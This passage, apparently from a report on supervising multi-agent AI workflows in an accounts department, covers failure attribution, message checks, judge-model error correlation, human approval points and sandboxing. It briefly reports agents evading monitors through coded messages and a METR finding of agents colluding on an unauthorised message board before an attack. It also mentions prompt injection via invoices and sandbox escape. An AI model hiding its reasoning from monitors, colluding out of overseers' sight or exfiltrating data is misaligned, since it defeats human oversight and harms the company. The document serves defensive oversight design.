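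*AgentStepper* (2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy, because participants looked for known bugs in coding agents. In one case, an agent's code change had not taken effect, although the tool had reported success. Three of the five people using the AgentStepper debugger found this bug, compared with one person in the control group. The debugger showed the code before and after each step, so this result is limited evidence for logging state changes as well as the tool's reply. People who knew language-model agents well generally scored higher on a related task that tested their understanding of a run, so an accounts clerk might do worse than these participants.

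In *XAgen* (2025), users compared a new display with raw logs plus AgentOps, a commercial tracing tool, and liked the flowchart of the workflow best. This result shows what users preferred, but people may prefer a display that does not help them find more errors.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

After a wrong payment, the manager wants to know which agent made the mistake and where. Researchers call finding this out failure attribution, and they usually start with Who&When, the collection that supplied most of Wang and colleagues' sample. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the invoice example, the decisive error is the first agent's misreading.

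Three experts on AI agents spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. The benchmark uses their consensus as the answer key, so it gives no accuracy score for people. But the time they spent and their uncertainty suggest that the task is hard even for specialists who can read the whole log.

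In 2025, models' best scores were only 53.5% for naming the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Results in 2026 were much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each trace into a graph of what later steps took from earlier ones. A second model then followed the graph backwards, checking it against the original log. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also traced errors through the run, looked separately for agents stuck in loops, and asked a model which repair would have made the run succeed.

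The table separates Who&When's 126 short runs (about 9 steps on average) from its 58 long ones (about 52). Some tests supplied the correct answer to the task, which makes attribution easier.

| Study | Runs | Correct answer supplied | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | Average of both settings | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Short | No | 71.2% | 55.2% |
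| Liao and colleagues | Short | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Long | No | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | Long | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | Short and long | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

On short runs, the best methods find the exact step about half the time, compared with 19% for random guessing. On long runs, they find it about a third of the time, compared with 4% for random guessing. A company's own runs may be more like those in LongRCA, where the best method was right in fewer than one case in four and its guesses were on average 35 steps away from the labelled step.

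Some papers also count near misses, which can make the results look better than they are. Bakish and colleagues' method came within three steps of the right step in 84% of short runs, but a window of three steps either side covers most of a nine-step run. A near miss is still useful to a person who can read the neighbouring steps. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that checks one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of Who&When runs and came within three steps in about 60%.

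Much of the improvement since 2025 comes from better models. Claude Opus 5 found the exact step in 46.4% of the short runs from the raw log alone. Grouping each agent's consecutive steps raised that to 48.8%, or three more runs out of 125. With Bakish and colleagues' full method, the model found the step in eleven more runs than with the raw log. The same grouping helped the older Claude Sonnet 4 far more, raising its score from 20.6% to 48.4%. Layout may therefore matter most to readers who struggle with the raw log, as most managers probably do, although the experiment did not test people.

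A good layout can also save money. On LongRCA, Luo and colleagues' method scored slightly higher than the most accurate competing method while using about 22,000 tokens per run, roughly a tenth as many. They did not test whether correcting the step their method identifies would make the run succeed.

The answer keys also have problems. The experts judged what a correction would have done without rerunning the task. Many of the long runs ended in the content-filter crashes that Wang and colleagues found, for which no agent was responsible, so a method that correctly blamed no agent could lose points on those runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents 289 logs with several annotators' views of which steps caused the failure, instead of a single answer.

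The Who&When Pro dataset uses planted errors, so no one has to judge afterwards what caused a failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with known causes. Planted errors may differ from natural ones, and the data can reveal where they are. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove such data for its tests.

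Some failures have no decisive step. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable, as with the drifting "verified" labels. They conclude that only the participating agents as a group can then be blamed. They suggest deciding in advance which person is accountable for each part of the system, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a culprit. Given how accurately models can currently identify the decisive step, that seems wise for ordinary failures too. A manager can use a model's answer to decide where to start reading, but it isn't enough to justify disciplining a supplier or rebuilding an agent.

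### Stated reasons and unlogged channels

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but Reid and colleagues caution that this text may not match the strategy the model actually follows. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the annotator marked 43 of the 95 failed runs as having a mismatch between reasoning and action. The text is still worth logging because models use it as working space, and for some tasks they cannot reach the answer without writing certain steps down.

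The safest way to use an agent's stated reason is to check it against the recorded events. For example, if the payment agent writes "I compared the amount with the invoice" but the trace contains no call that opened the scanned invoice, the agent did not make the comparison. This check works for claims about actions, which leave a record, but not for claims about why the agent preferred one action to another.

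Reid and colleagues warn that training for performance may also push models to reason in more efficient notation that people cannot follow. If a company trains its agents to score well with a monitor, the agents may learn to hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect, possibly by using coded messages. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping monitors' scores out of training. They also suggest having software paraphrase messages between agents, which would disrupt many hidden codes but not all.

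A log also misses any channel that nobody connected to it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports a finding by the non-profit METR that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately in a July 2026 security test, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those were research systems with reduced safeguards, but agents could also communicate through ordinary office software, such as comments in a spreadsheet or drafts in a shared mailbox. A company can catch more of this traffic by logging activity at points every agent must pass through, such as file storage and the network connection, as well as the agents' own messages.

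### Testing whether reviewers can reconstruct a run

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute propose testing directly whether this recording has made the work readable. From time to time, the company picks some completed runs and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened and why, including which evidence the agents used and where somebody could have stepped in. It then measures how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took, which handoffs they missed and how confident they were.

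For the invoice, a reviewer who reconstructed the run well would say that the reading agent got the total wrong, that the matching agent compared it only with the standing order's maximum, and that a person could have caught the error at the first handoff. Someone with more time and full access would have to prepare that answer beforehand. The sample should include known failures, because nothing went wrong in most completed runs, and a reviewer could pass on those by describing the normal procedure.

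Gradient Institute's proposal includes neither a pass mark nor results from a company that has tried it. But it measures accuracy and confidence together, which matters because a clear display can raise confidence without improving accuracy, as the DiLLS study may have shown. The manufacturer could also give half its reviewers the raw trace and the other half the view by business step to find out whether the view is worth its cost. If reviewers repeatedly fail to explain where an agent got a figure, the agents may be using a channel that the company does not log.

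## Automatic checks on messages between agents

A clerk cannot read every message that four agents exchange while processing hundreds of invoices, but software placed between the agents can inspect the messages first. It can pass a message on, return it to the sender or hold it for a person to review. The cheapest checks are a few lines of ordinary code, and the most expensive use a second language model to read the message and its supporting evidence.

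### Format rules and contracts

A schema lists the fields a message must contain and the kind of value each may hold. The manufacturer's schema might require a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount in euros. A range rule limits those values, for example by requiring an amount between zero and €200,000, the ceiling of the standing order. The misread €124,000 passes both checks. A limit of €100,000 would stop it, but would also stop every genuine invoice above that amount. It would still let through a €1,240 invoice misread as €12,400.

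A contract is a fixed set of rules on what each step may output, drawn from the company's agreements and policies. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) gives the example of a pricing agent that applies a 40% discount when the customer's terms allow 10%. The message is well formed and the arithmetic is correct, so it passes a schema check, but a contract blocks it before the next agent issues the bill.

A contract would stop the misread invoice if it required the total to equal the sum of the line items, provided the first agent read the lines correctly and got only the total wrong. On an invoice with a single line, the agent might enter the same wrong figure for both the line and the total, and the invoice would pass. A rule that the amount must stay the same from one handoff to the next would not catch the error, because the later agents copy €124,000 unchanged.

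Maat applies contracts to handoffs between agents without a language model. Its developer tested it on six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents, including hospital triage, insurance claims and a process from sales lead to invoice. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and relied on data with planted errors. The 522 trials compared three settings: no checks, checks that only logged problems, and checks that halted the work. In one insurance run, Maat stopped a payout of €1,310 when the policy allowed only €810.

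The first version of the paper reported better results in all six workflows, but Elina withdrew that claim after reading all 94 halts by hand. Of the halts, 45 had stopped a planted error, 13 had stopped an error that nobody had planted, and one was a justified request for help. The other 35 were false trips, so about one in five of the 174 runs with halting switched on stopped when the output was correct. In 22 of the false trips, Maat had carried over a record of failures from earlier trials, switched to its strictest setting and then failed to detect provenance that the agents had supplied. In eight, it treated a legitimately empty answer, such as no known allergies, as missing.

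If halts without a confirmed cause count as failures, the checked runs scored lower than the unchecked ones in four of the six workflows. If those runs are excluded, the checked runs scored 8% to 29% higher in five workflows and about the same in software development, where agents often returned to the original specification anyway. Excluding those runs favors Maat, and the hospital triage comparison then includes only nine pairs of runs. Elina recommends starting a new contract in the setting that only logs problems. The manufacturer could then find its own faulty rules before they hold up payments.

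### Comparison with an outside record

A check can also compare the message with a record from outside the agents' exchange. Whether this catches the misread invoice depends on the record. The standing order contains only a ceiling, so the amount passes. A check against a delivery record showing goods worth €12,400 would block it. A comparison with the supplier's past invoices would flag the amount if none had exceeded €15,000, but it would also flag a genuine large order. The supplier's balance would not help, because the third agent has already added the €124,000 to it.

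Xie and colleagues tested a message filter alongside their model of how errors spread. The filter splits each message into single claims and compares them with its own record of confirmed claims, which it builds as the agents work. It passes claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns any that contradict them to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite the message.

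Many claims do neither, and the filter handles these in one of three modes. Speed mode tags them as uncertain and passes them on. Balanced mode looks up those from influential agents, such as an orchestrator, and Strict mode looks up all of them. The first agent's €124,000 contradicts nothing, so in Speed mode it would reach the matching agent tagged as uncertain. Strict mode would catch it only if the filter could look up the scan or the delivery record. If the filter confirmed the wrong amount, it would later reject a correct reading as a contradiction.

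In the tests, Xie and colleagues planted false claims in three frameworks while agents worked on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. They stated some claims plainly and presented others as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table averages the results over all three kinds. Tokens and time are averages for runs that ended in a usable result without the planted claim.

| Defence | Planted claim kept out of result | Usable result without the claim | Tokens | Seconds |
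|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, Speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, which blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |

The paper's abstract reports prevention "in at least 89% of runs", but 89% is Speed mode's average, not its minimum. In the LangGraph framework, when the claim was presented as company policy, Speed mode kept it out of only 58% of runs. The benefit for ordinary mistakes is harder to judge because plainly stated claims seldom reached the result even without a filter.

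AGrail replaced suspicious messages with a placeholder, which kept out most of the planted claims but left the agents with too little information to finish the task. By contrast, when Xie and colleagues let the filter detect false claims but not block them, the claims stayed out of only 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no filter, and the filter still used about 35,000 tokens per run.

### Clarifying questions and judge models

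An automatic check can also ask an agent about a doubtful message before passing it on. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small language model that reads each handoff and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. They trained it on examples from a stronger model, then refined it with rewards that penalised unnecessary questions.

For the misread invoice, AgentAsk might ask the first agent to confirm the total. If that agent opens the scan again, it may notice the decimal point. If it answers from the text already in its context, it will probably confirm €124,000. Questions seem better suited to missing details, such as the currency, than to wrong values. Lin and colleagues labelled errors in 824 logs of agents' work and found that 29% were missing details and 37% were wrong or distorted values. In their tests, AgentAsk needed no follow-up for 82.5%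 of its questions about missing details and 75.4% of those about wrong values. These figures measure how often it stopped asking, not how often the answer was right.

The tests used five public benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with no planted errors. AgentAsk raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in each of four multi-agent frameworks, removing about one in six wrong answers. The abstract's figure of up to 4.69% comes from using GPT-5 to ask the questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, AgentAsk raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.9% and increased delay by 8% and cost by 5%. With GPT-5 asking the questions, accuracy reached 95.1%, but delay increased by 29% and cost by 34%.

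A judge model can assess any message, including one that no fixed rule covers. If it receives only the first agent's message, it has no more information than the matching agent and will probably accept the €124,000. If it also receives the scan, it can compare the two, but it has to process an image for every invoice and may misread the same smudge.

*COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to monitor agents while they work. When the monitor detects an error with high confidence, the software rolls the work back to just before the faulty step. The agent then tries again, with its failed answer and an explanation of the mistake in its context. The other agents do not wait for the monitor, so they may already be building on the error when the correction arrives. In the accounts department, the payment could go out before the monitor finished checking, unless the manufacturer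 made that step wait.

COCO's tests used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four benchmarks covering arithmetic, general knowledge, programming and sentence writing. The errors in these tests were ones the models made themselves. The table gives average scores.

| Model doing the work | No monitor | Monitored by the same model | Monitored by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
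| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 58.5% | 63.6% |

Llama gained almost nothing from monitoring itself but 5.5 points when Qwen monitored it. Liang and colleagues recommend using a different model as the monitor because it may catch errors that the first one misses. But Qwen is also the stronger model, averaging 68.5% alone to Llama's 55.5%, and it gained about as much from monitoring itself as from being monitored by Llama. The results therefore support using a capable monitor at least as much as using a different one.

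### Why a second model is not an independent check

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

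This matters if the manufacturer has two models read each scan and holds any invoice on which they disagree. When both are wrong, the check catches the error only if their figures differ, and the smudged decimal point could mislead both in the same way. Judge models have a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the judge overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

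The 60% figure does not show how often two models are wrong at the same time. Suppose that 1,000 misread invoices go past two checkers, either of which can stop a payment, and that each checker misses 100 of them. Its miss rate, m, is then 0.1. If r is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, the share that both miss is

m² + r·m·(1 − m)

| How the checkers' errors relate | r | Misread invoices that both miss |
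|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 |
| Slightly shared | 0.07 | 16 |
| Strongly shared | 0.56 | 60 |
| Identical | 1 | 100 |

The second checker catches 90 of the 100 invoices that the first one missed if their errors are independent, but only 40 if their errors are strongly correlated.

The two middle values of r come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked models to choose the better of two responses. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, and these models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The average correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Reading invoices is a different task, so the counts in the table are only illustrative.

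The small models were much less accurate, but a weaker model can still be the better choice for the second checker. If it misses 300 of the 1,000 invoices instead of 100 and r is 0.07, about 40 get past both checkers, compared with 60 for two better checkers that make many of the same errors. The weaker checker would probably also stop more correct invoices.

Adding more models of the same kind helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on short reasoning tasks about pairs of sentences. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r), where r is the average correlation between judges. With nine judges and the measured correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost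 never have been unanimously wrong. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on the other two.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

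Models that a company chooses from different providers may still share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers shared errors about as much as three Google models did. Mixing leading and small models gave more independent evidence, but a vote of all eleven models was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. How a company combines the answers also matters, because a majority vote can override the only model that detected the error.

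Outside evidence, such as a delivery record, would help more with the misread invoice, because two models would both have to read the same smudge. A fixed rule can then compare the two amounts and will always flag the difference between €124,000 and €12,400, as long as they come from separate sources. Fixed rules can also be wrong, as Maat's false trips showed, but a faulty rule fails the same way every time, which makes it easier to find and correct.

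### Delay, cost and correct messages blocked

Checks vary widely in how much they slow the work. In a separate test by Xie and colleagues, runs with no defence averaged 7,365 tokens and 41 seconds. Even Speed mode appears to use almost three times as many tokens and take more than three times as long. COCO took 22.7 seconds per arithmetic problem when Qwen monitored itself and 15.0 seconds when Llama was the monitor. The workflow without COCO took 15.6 seconds, but it included an extra analysis step, added to match the monitor's workload, and might have been faster without that step.

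Maat's rules need no model calls, and its halts can save money because the later agents never run. In the runs Elina kept for the fairer comparison, the cost of model calls fell by 17% to 53% in four workflows and hardly changed in the other two. A false trip also saves model calls, but the company then has to find out why Maat stopped a correct invoice, and restart the work.

A two-minute delay hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days, so blocking correct messages is probably the bigger problem. Suppose the manufacturer receives 10,000 invoices and its agents misread 50. A check that catches 90% of the misread invoices but also stops 2% of the correct ones would stop 45 misread invoices and 199 correct ones, so about four in five alarms would be false. If a second check also stopped 2% of correct invoices, independently of the first, and either check could stop a payment, the two together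 would stop about 394 correct invoices.

Elina's audit counts wrongful halts directly. The main results for the other three methods are final accuracy, delay and cost, which can miss cases where the software blocked a correct message and later let it through. The manufacturer would need to count these wrongful blocks itself by recording every blocked message and having a clerk examine a sample.

### Where a scripted workflow is enough

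Some handoffs do not need an agent on either side. Reid and colleagues say the advantage of an agent is that it can solve a problem in several steps, try different strategies and adapt to the results. Matching an invoice to an order, updating a balance and preparing a payment normally follow the same steps each time, so an ordinary program can do all three. It can copy the amount from one database field to the next without a language model that could alter it on the way.

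The manufacturer would then need a model only to read the scan, and one check to compare the result with the delivery record. If the supplier sent an electronic invoice with the amount in a data field, the manufacturer would not need the model either.

COCO's results also suggest that removing agents can be an alternative to monitoring them. On the arithmetic benchmark, Qwen scored 68.1% alone, 64.0% in a multi-agent workflow, and 69.9% in that workflow with Llama as the monitor. About 70% of the improvement from COCO therefore only offset the drop caused by using the workflow.

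A script handles exceptions poorly, such as a note that reads "deposit only, balance to follow" or one invoice that covers two orders. The manufacturer could send only those cases to an agent. That would leave few enough agent messages that a judge model with access to the scan could check each one.

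## Approval points where the work waits for a person

Some invoices will fail an automatic check, and the manufacturer may want a person to approve others even if they pass. An approval point can handle both cases, but each one takes staff time and delays payment, so the manufacturer has to choose carefully where to put them.

### One approval from start to finish

Suppose the payment agent asks the bank software to send €124,000 to the supplier. The manufacturer requires a signature for payments above €10,000, so the software holds the request. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules to decide which requests need approval. A language model that reads the same invoice as the agent is a poor choice for this, because text planted in the invoice could lead it to rate the payment as low-risk. A model can still give a second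 opinion if the final decision follows a fixed rule.

At an approval point, the software saves the state of the run so that the run can resume hours later from where it stopped. In AWS's workflow service, the workflow issues a token and pauses. An approval application shows the request to the reviewer and returns the token with her decision. The agents should have no access to the token, since an agent that had it could approve its own request. AWS also recommends storing the evidence before notifying the reviewer, because a file could otherwise change between the agent's request and the review.

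According to the same guidance, a request that shows only the proposed action turns review into a formality. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) describes a fuller "evidence packet" for scanned financial documents, with the extracted value, the exact printed text and its place on the page, any conversion the software applied, the software's confidence, and the results of consistency checks. The same amount may be printed as "1.250,00" on a German invoice and "1,250.00" on a British one, so keeping the printed text separate from the converted number helps a clerk tell a misread digit from a misinterpreted comma.

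The clerk should be able to approve the request, reject it, correct the amount, or pass it to a colleague. A correction has to send the work back to the reading step, because the third agent has already added €124,000 to the supplier's balance. If she changed only the payment, the records would show that the manufacturer still owed €111,600.

Every request also needs a time limit, or it could wait indefinitely for a clerk who is on holiday. AWS recommends passing overdue requests to a second reviewer or a manager, then defaulting to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, also requires refusal when nobody answers in time. If silence counted as consent, actions would go ahead unreviewed whenever reviewers were overloaded. But refusal may leave a supplier unpaid. For an invoice due in 30 days, the manufacturer could give the clerk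 one working day and her manager another, then keep the payment blocked and alert them both.

The facts may change while a request waits. Somebody may pay the invoice by hand, or the supplier may issue a credit note. Reid and colleagues recommend a permission check at every privileged action, and the software should check the facts at the same time. Just before paying, it would confirm that the invoice is still unpaid, the order is still open and the bank details match those the clerk saw. If anything differs, the request goes back to the clerk.

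### Tying the approval to one exact payment

If a clerk approves only "pay invoice 8841", the approval would still seem to apply if the amount changed afterwards. The amount can change without bad intent. When a call to the bank fails, the payment agent may write a new one with a different amount, because a language model does not always produce the same text twice. The approval therefore has to specify the payee, account, amount, currency and invoice number.

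Software can enforce this by computing a fingerprint of those fields when the clerk approves and again just before payment. If even one digit has changed, the fingerprints differ and the software blocks the payment. The approval should also work only once, because a retry after a lost connection could otherwise pay the supplier twice. The payment software has to look up the approval itself rather than rely on another agent's message about it.

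Some payments are so regular that approving each one wastes time. For such cases, AWS describes persistent trust grants, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that fit it run without further approval. It advises limiting each grant to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it easy to revoke. A reasonable grant would be "Pay the landlord €8,000 on the first of each month, to this account, until December." "Pay the landlord's invoices" would be too broad because it sets no limit on the amount, so a misread rent invoice would go through.

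### Sorting actions by risk

AWS suggests letting agents read data without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders. Stricter approval can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel, such as a phone call. Reid and colleagues would instead let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserve human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence.

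The third agent may update supplier balances hundreds of times a day. A clerk would approve every update under AWS's baseline but almost none under Reid and colleagues' rule. The more permissive rule seems better here because the manufacturer can restore an earlier balance.

Whether an action can be undone often depends on time. If the bank sends scheduled payments at 4 p.m., the manufacturer can cancel one at 3 p.m. but not at 5 p.m. It could let an agent schedule a payment and have a clerk review it afterwards, as long as she does so before 4 p.m. *SARC* treats such a review as too slow if the average wait is longer than the time in which somebody can still undo the action. The company then has to add reviewers, ask for review earlier or block the action.

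A rule that a person must approve any invoice over a set limit, such as €10,000, is easy to apply but can miss large bills. A supplier could split an €18,000 bill into two invoices of €9,000, so the rule should also count each supplier's total over a week or a month. The agent could also misread a €12,400 invoice as €1,240, which would then be paid without approval. Underpayment is less serious than overpayment, though, because the supplier will probably complain.

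A request is novel if it involves a first invoice, a new bank account or an amount far outside the supplier's usual range. AWS adds other signals, such as the time of day, the source of the request and how often similar requests have arrived. A payment to a new account at 3 a.m. would then need approval even if it were small. An action has an outside effect if it reaches someone beyond the company, who may act on it before the company can correct it. For example, a supplier may ship goods because of a wrong remittance notice, whereas a wrong ledger entry stays inside the accounts department.

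### Approval points in the accounts department

With these criteria, the manufacturer might place its approval points as follows.

| Action | Who approves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an invoice | A clerk, only if a check fails or the scan is unclear | No money has moved, and comparing one figure with the scan is quick |
| Matching an invoice to an order | A clerk, only if no order fits or several do | The match is reversible, but an agent may lack the information to choose |
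| Updating a supplier's balance | Nobody | The company can restore the old balance |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | A person makes the change after phoning a number already on file | A wrong account would misdirect every later payment |
| Paying a known supplier up to €10,000 | Nobody, if all checks pass | The likely loss is too small to justify reviewing each payment |
| Paying more than €10,000, or paying any new supplier or account | A clerk, with the scan in view | Money is hard to recover once it has left |
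| Paying more than €100,000 | Two people who decide separately | One person's mistake could cost too much |

The main approval point is at payment, three steps after the misreading. Having a person approve every reading would keep the wrong amount out of the supplier's record, but it would not catch mistakes by the other three agents, which all act before the payment step. The weakness of approving at payment is that the clerk can no longer rely on the other agents' entries and has to compare the amount with the scan.

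This follows the consulting firm Bain's advice that, for high-stakes or irreversible actions, an agent should state its plan and act only after a person confirms it. Bain gives no test results for this advice. It also notes that no supervisor can review thousands of actions a day, so the table leaves most routine work without an approval point.

### How much reviewer time approvals need

Suppose the manufacturer grows and sends 600 items a day for approval, each taking four minutes to review. That is 40 hours of review a day, enough to occupy five people for eight hours each without a break. With four reviewers, the backlog would grow by eight hours a day and reach 40 hours, or 600 items, after a five-day week. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) tracks such a backlog by adding each period's new review work to what was left over and subtracting the reviewers' capacity.

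Items can also wait a long time when reviewers have enough hours on average, because work arrives unevenly. The simplest queue model has one reviewer. If she can handle μ items an hour and λ arrive, the average time an item spends in the system, including its review, is

1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours

A reviewer who needs four minutes per item can handle 15 an hour. If 12 items arrive an hour, the average item spends 20 minutes waiting and being reviewed. If 14 arrive, it spends an hour. The two extra items triple the time because they use up most of the reviewer's spare capacity. At 15 or more arrivals an hour, the queue and the average wait keep growing.

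The model assumes items arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are long. One reviewer takes the items in order without a break, and the queue has been running long enough for the average wait to stabilize. Real invoices often arrive in batches, which makes the waits longer. If 60 arrive together at 9 a.m., the reviewer will not finish the last one until 1 p.m.

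Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that drops the assumption about review times. The average wait before a review starts is

ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on the work, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. The simple model has c² = 1, which gives waits of 16 and 56 minutes, or totals of 20 and 60 minutes including the four-minute review. If every review took exactly four minutes, c² would be 0 and the totals would fall to 12 and 32 minutes. If occasional disputes raised c² to 4, the totals would rise to 44 and 144 minutes. Sending disputes to a different person could therefore shorten the wait for everything else.

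Sharing one queue among several reviewers also helps. The 600 items arrive at 75 an hour over an eight-hour day, which is exactly what five reviewers can handle, so the queue has no stable length. With a sixth reviewer, the average wait is about two and a half minutes, according to the standard formula for several servers, which *SARC* uses. The approval rule and the number of reviewers have to be set together, because lowering the signature limit from €10,000 to €5,000 sends more work to the same people.

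Long queues can also make reviews worse. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that a reviewer with a long queue has a reason to check fewer items and spend less time on each, since every extra minute spent on one item delays all the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some, because reviewers tire. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk tier, and tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and time per item. When the load exceeds the maximum, the company has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

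### When an approval is worth its cost

An approval pays for itself, on average, when

error rate × catch rate × avoidable loss > review cost + delay cost

The avoidable loss is the money the company would save by catching an error before the action instead of afterwards. If suppliers usually refund overpayments, the avoidable loss is much smaller than the overpayment.

Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of errors, each caught error saves €2,000, and reviewing an item costs €5 (say, €4 for four minutes of a clerk's time and €1 for the delay). If 1% of items contain an error, the expected saving is 0.01 × 0.6 × €2,000 = €12 per item, a net gain of €7. If only 0.1% do, the saving is €1.20, a net loss of €3.80. The approval breaks even at an error rate of about 0.42%, or one item in 240.

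The relevant error rate is the one among items that reach the reviewer. An automatic check that removes nine in ten errors could cut that rate from 1% to 0.1%, and reviewing everything that passed would then no longer be worth the cost. Reviewing the items the check stopped could still be worthwhile. In the earlier example of 10,000 invoices, the check stopped 45 misread invoices and 199 correct ones, an error rate of 18%. With the same catch rate and loss, reviewing each of these would cost €5 and save about €221 on average.

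Reviewers also reject correct items, and the test should include that cost:

(1 − error rate) × wrong rejection rate × cost of each wrong rejection

If the clerk rejects 2% of correct invoices and each one costs €50 in extra work and late fees, approval costs about €1 more per item, and the break-even error rate rises from 0.42% to 0.5%. If she rejects 10% and each costs €80, approval costs almost €8 more per item and no longer pays even when 1% of items contain an error. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which studies when to send a model's predictions to a person, also counts reviewers' false alarms along with their misses. To estimate these rates, the manufacturer needs to record the outcome of each review. Lonkar separates errors the reviewer corrected, errors she accepted, correct values she changed and unclear cases she passed on.

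The same test also gives the minimum loss that justifies an approval in each tier. If wrong rejections are ignored, an approval that costs €5 and catches 60% of errors is worthwhile only when the avoidable loss per error is at least €833 if 1% of items contain an error, or €8,333 if 0.1% do. A signature limit of €10,000 could therefore be sensible for a fairly accurate system if the manufacturer would lose most of a wrong payment. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that when reviewers have time for only some items, the company should send them the items with the largest expected saving. Each additional review then saves less than the one before.

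The test uses averages, which can understate the risk of a rare disaster. A company that could not survive losing €5 million should require approval for a payment of that size, even if errors are so rare that the formula would not require it.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can be worth using even if people review all its output, as long as checking the work is much quicker than doing it, as with copying fields from a document. This is less likely for judgements that take almost as long to check as to make.

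A reviewer may not need to check everything either. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer in a setup where each lookup took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours. Checking every line took 27 minutes, so it saved time only when the error rate was above 4.5%. A single lookup still caught about a third of the planted errors, so it would start to save time at an error rate of about 1.6%. People may search differently, but a clerk who checks only the total and the bank account could get much of the benefit in less than four minutes.

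### Replacing permission prompts with fixed boundaries

Some approvals become unnecessary if the agent cannot reach anything important. A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes adding one to Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asked the developer before changing files or running most commands. Inside the sandbox, the agent can run commands without asking, but it can change files only in the current working folder and connect only to approved servers. The developer gets a prompt when it tries to go further.

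In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. This is Anthropic's own figure for its own product, and it measures interruptions, not errors that people caught or missed. Anthropic also says that a sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send private files to an attacker, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

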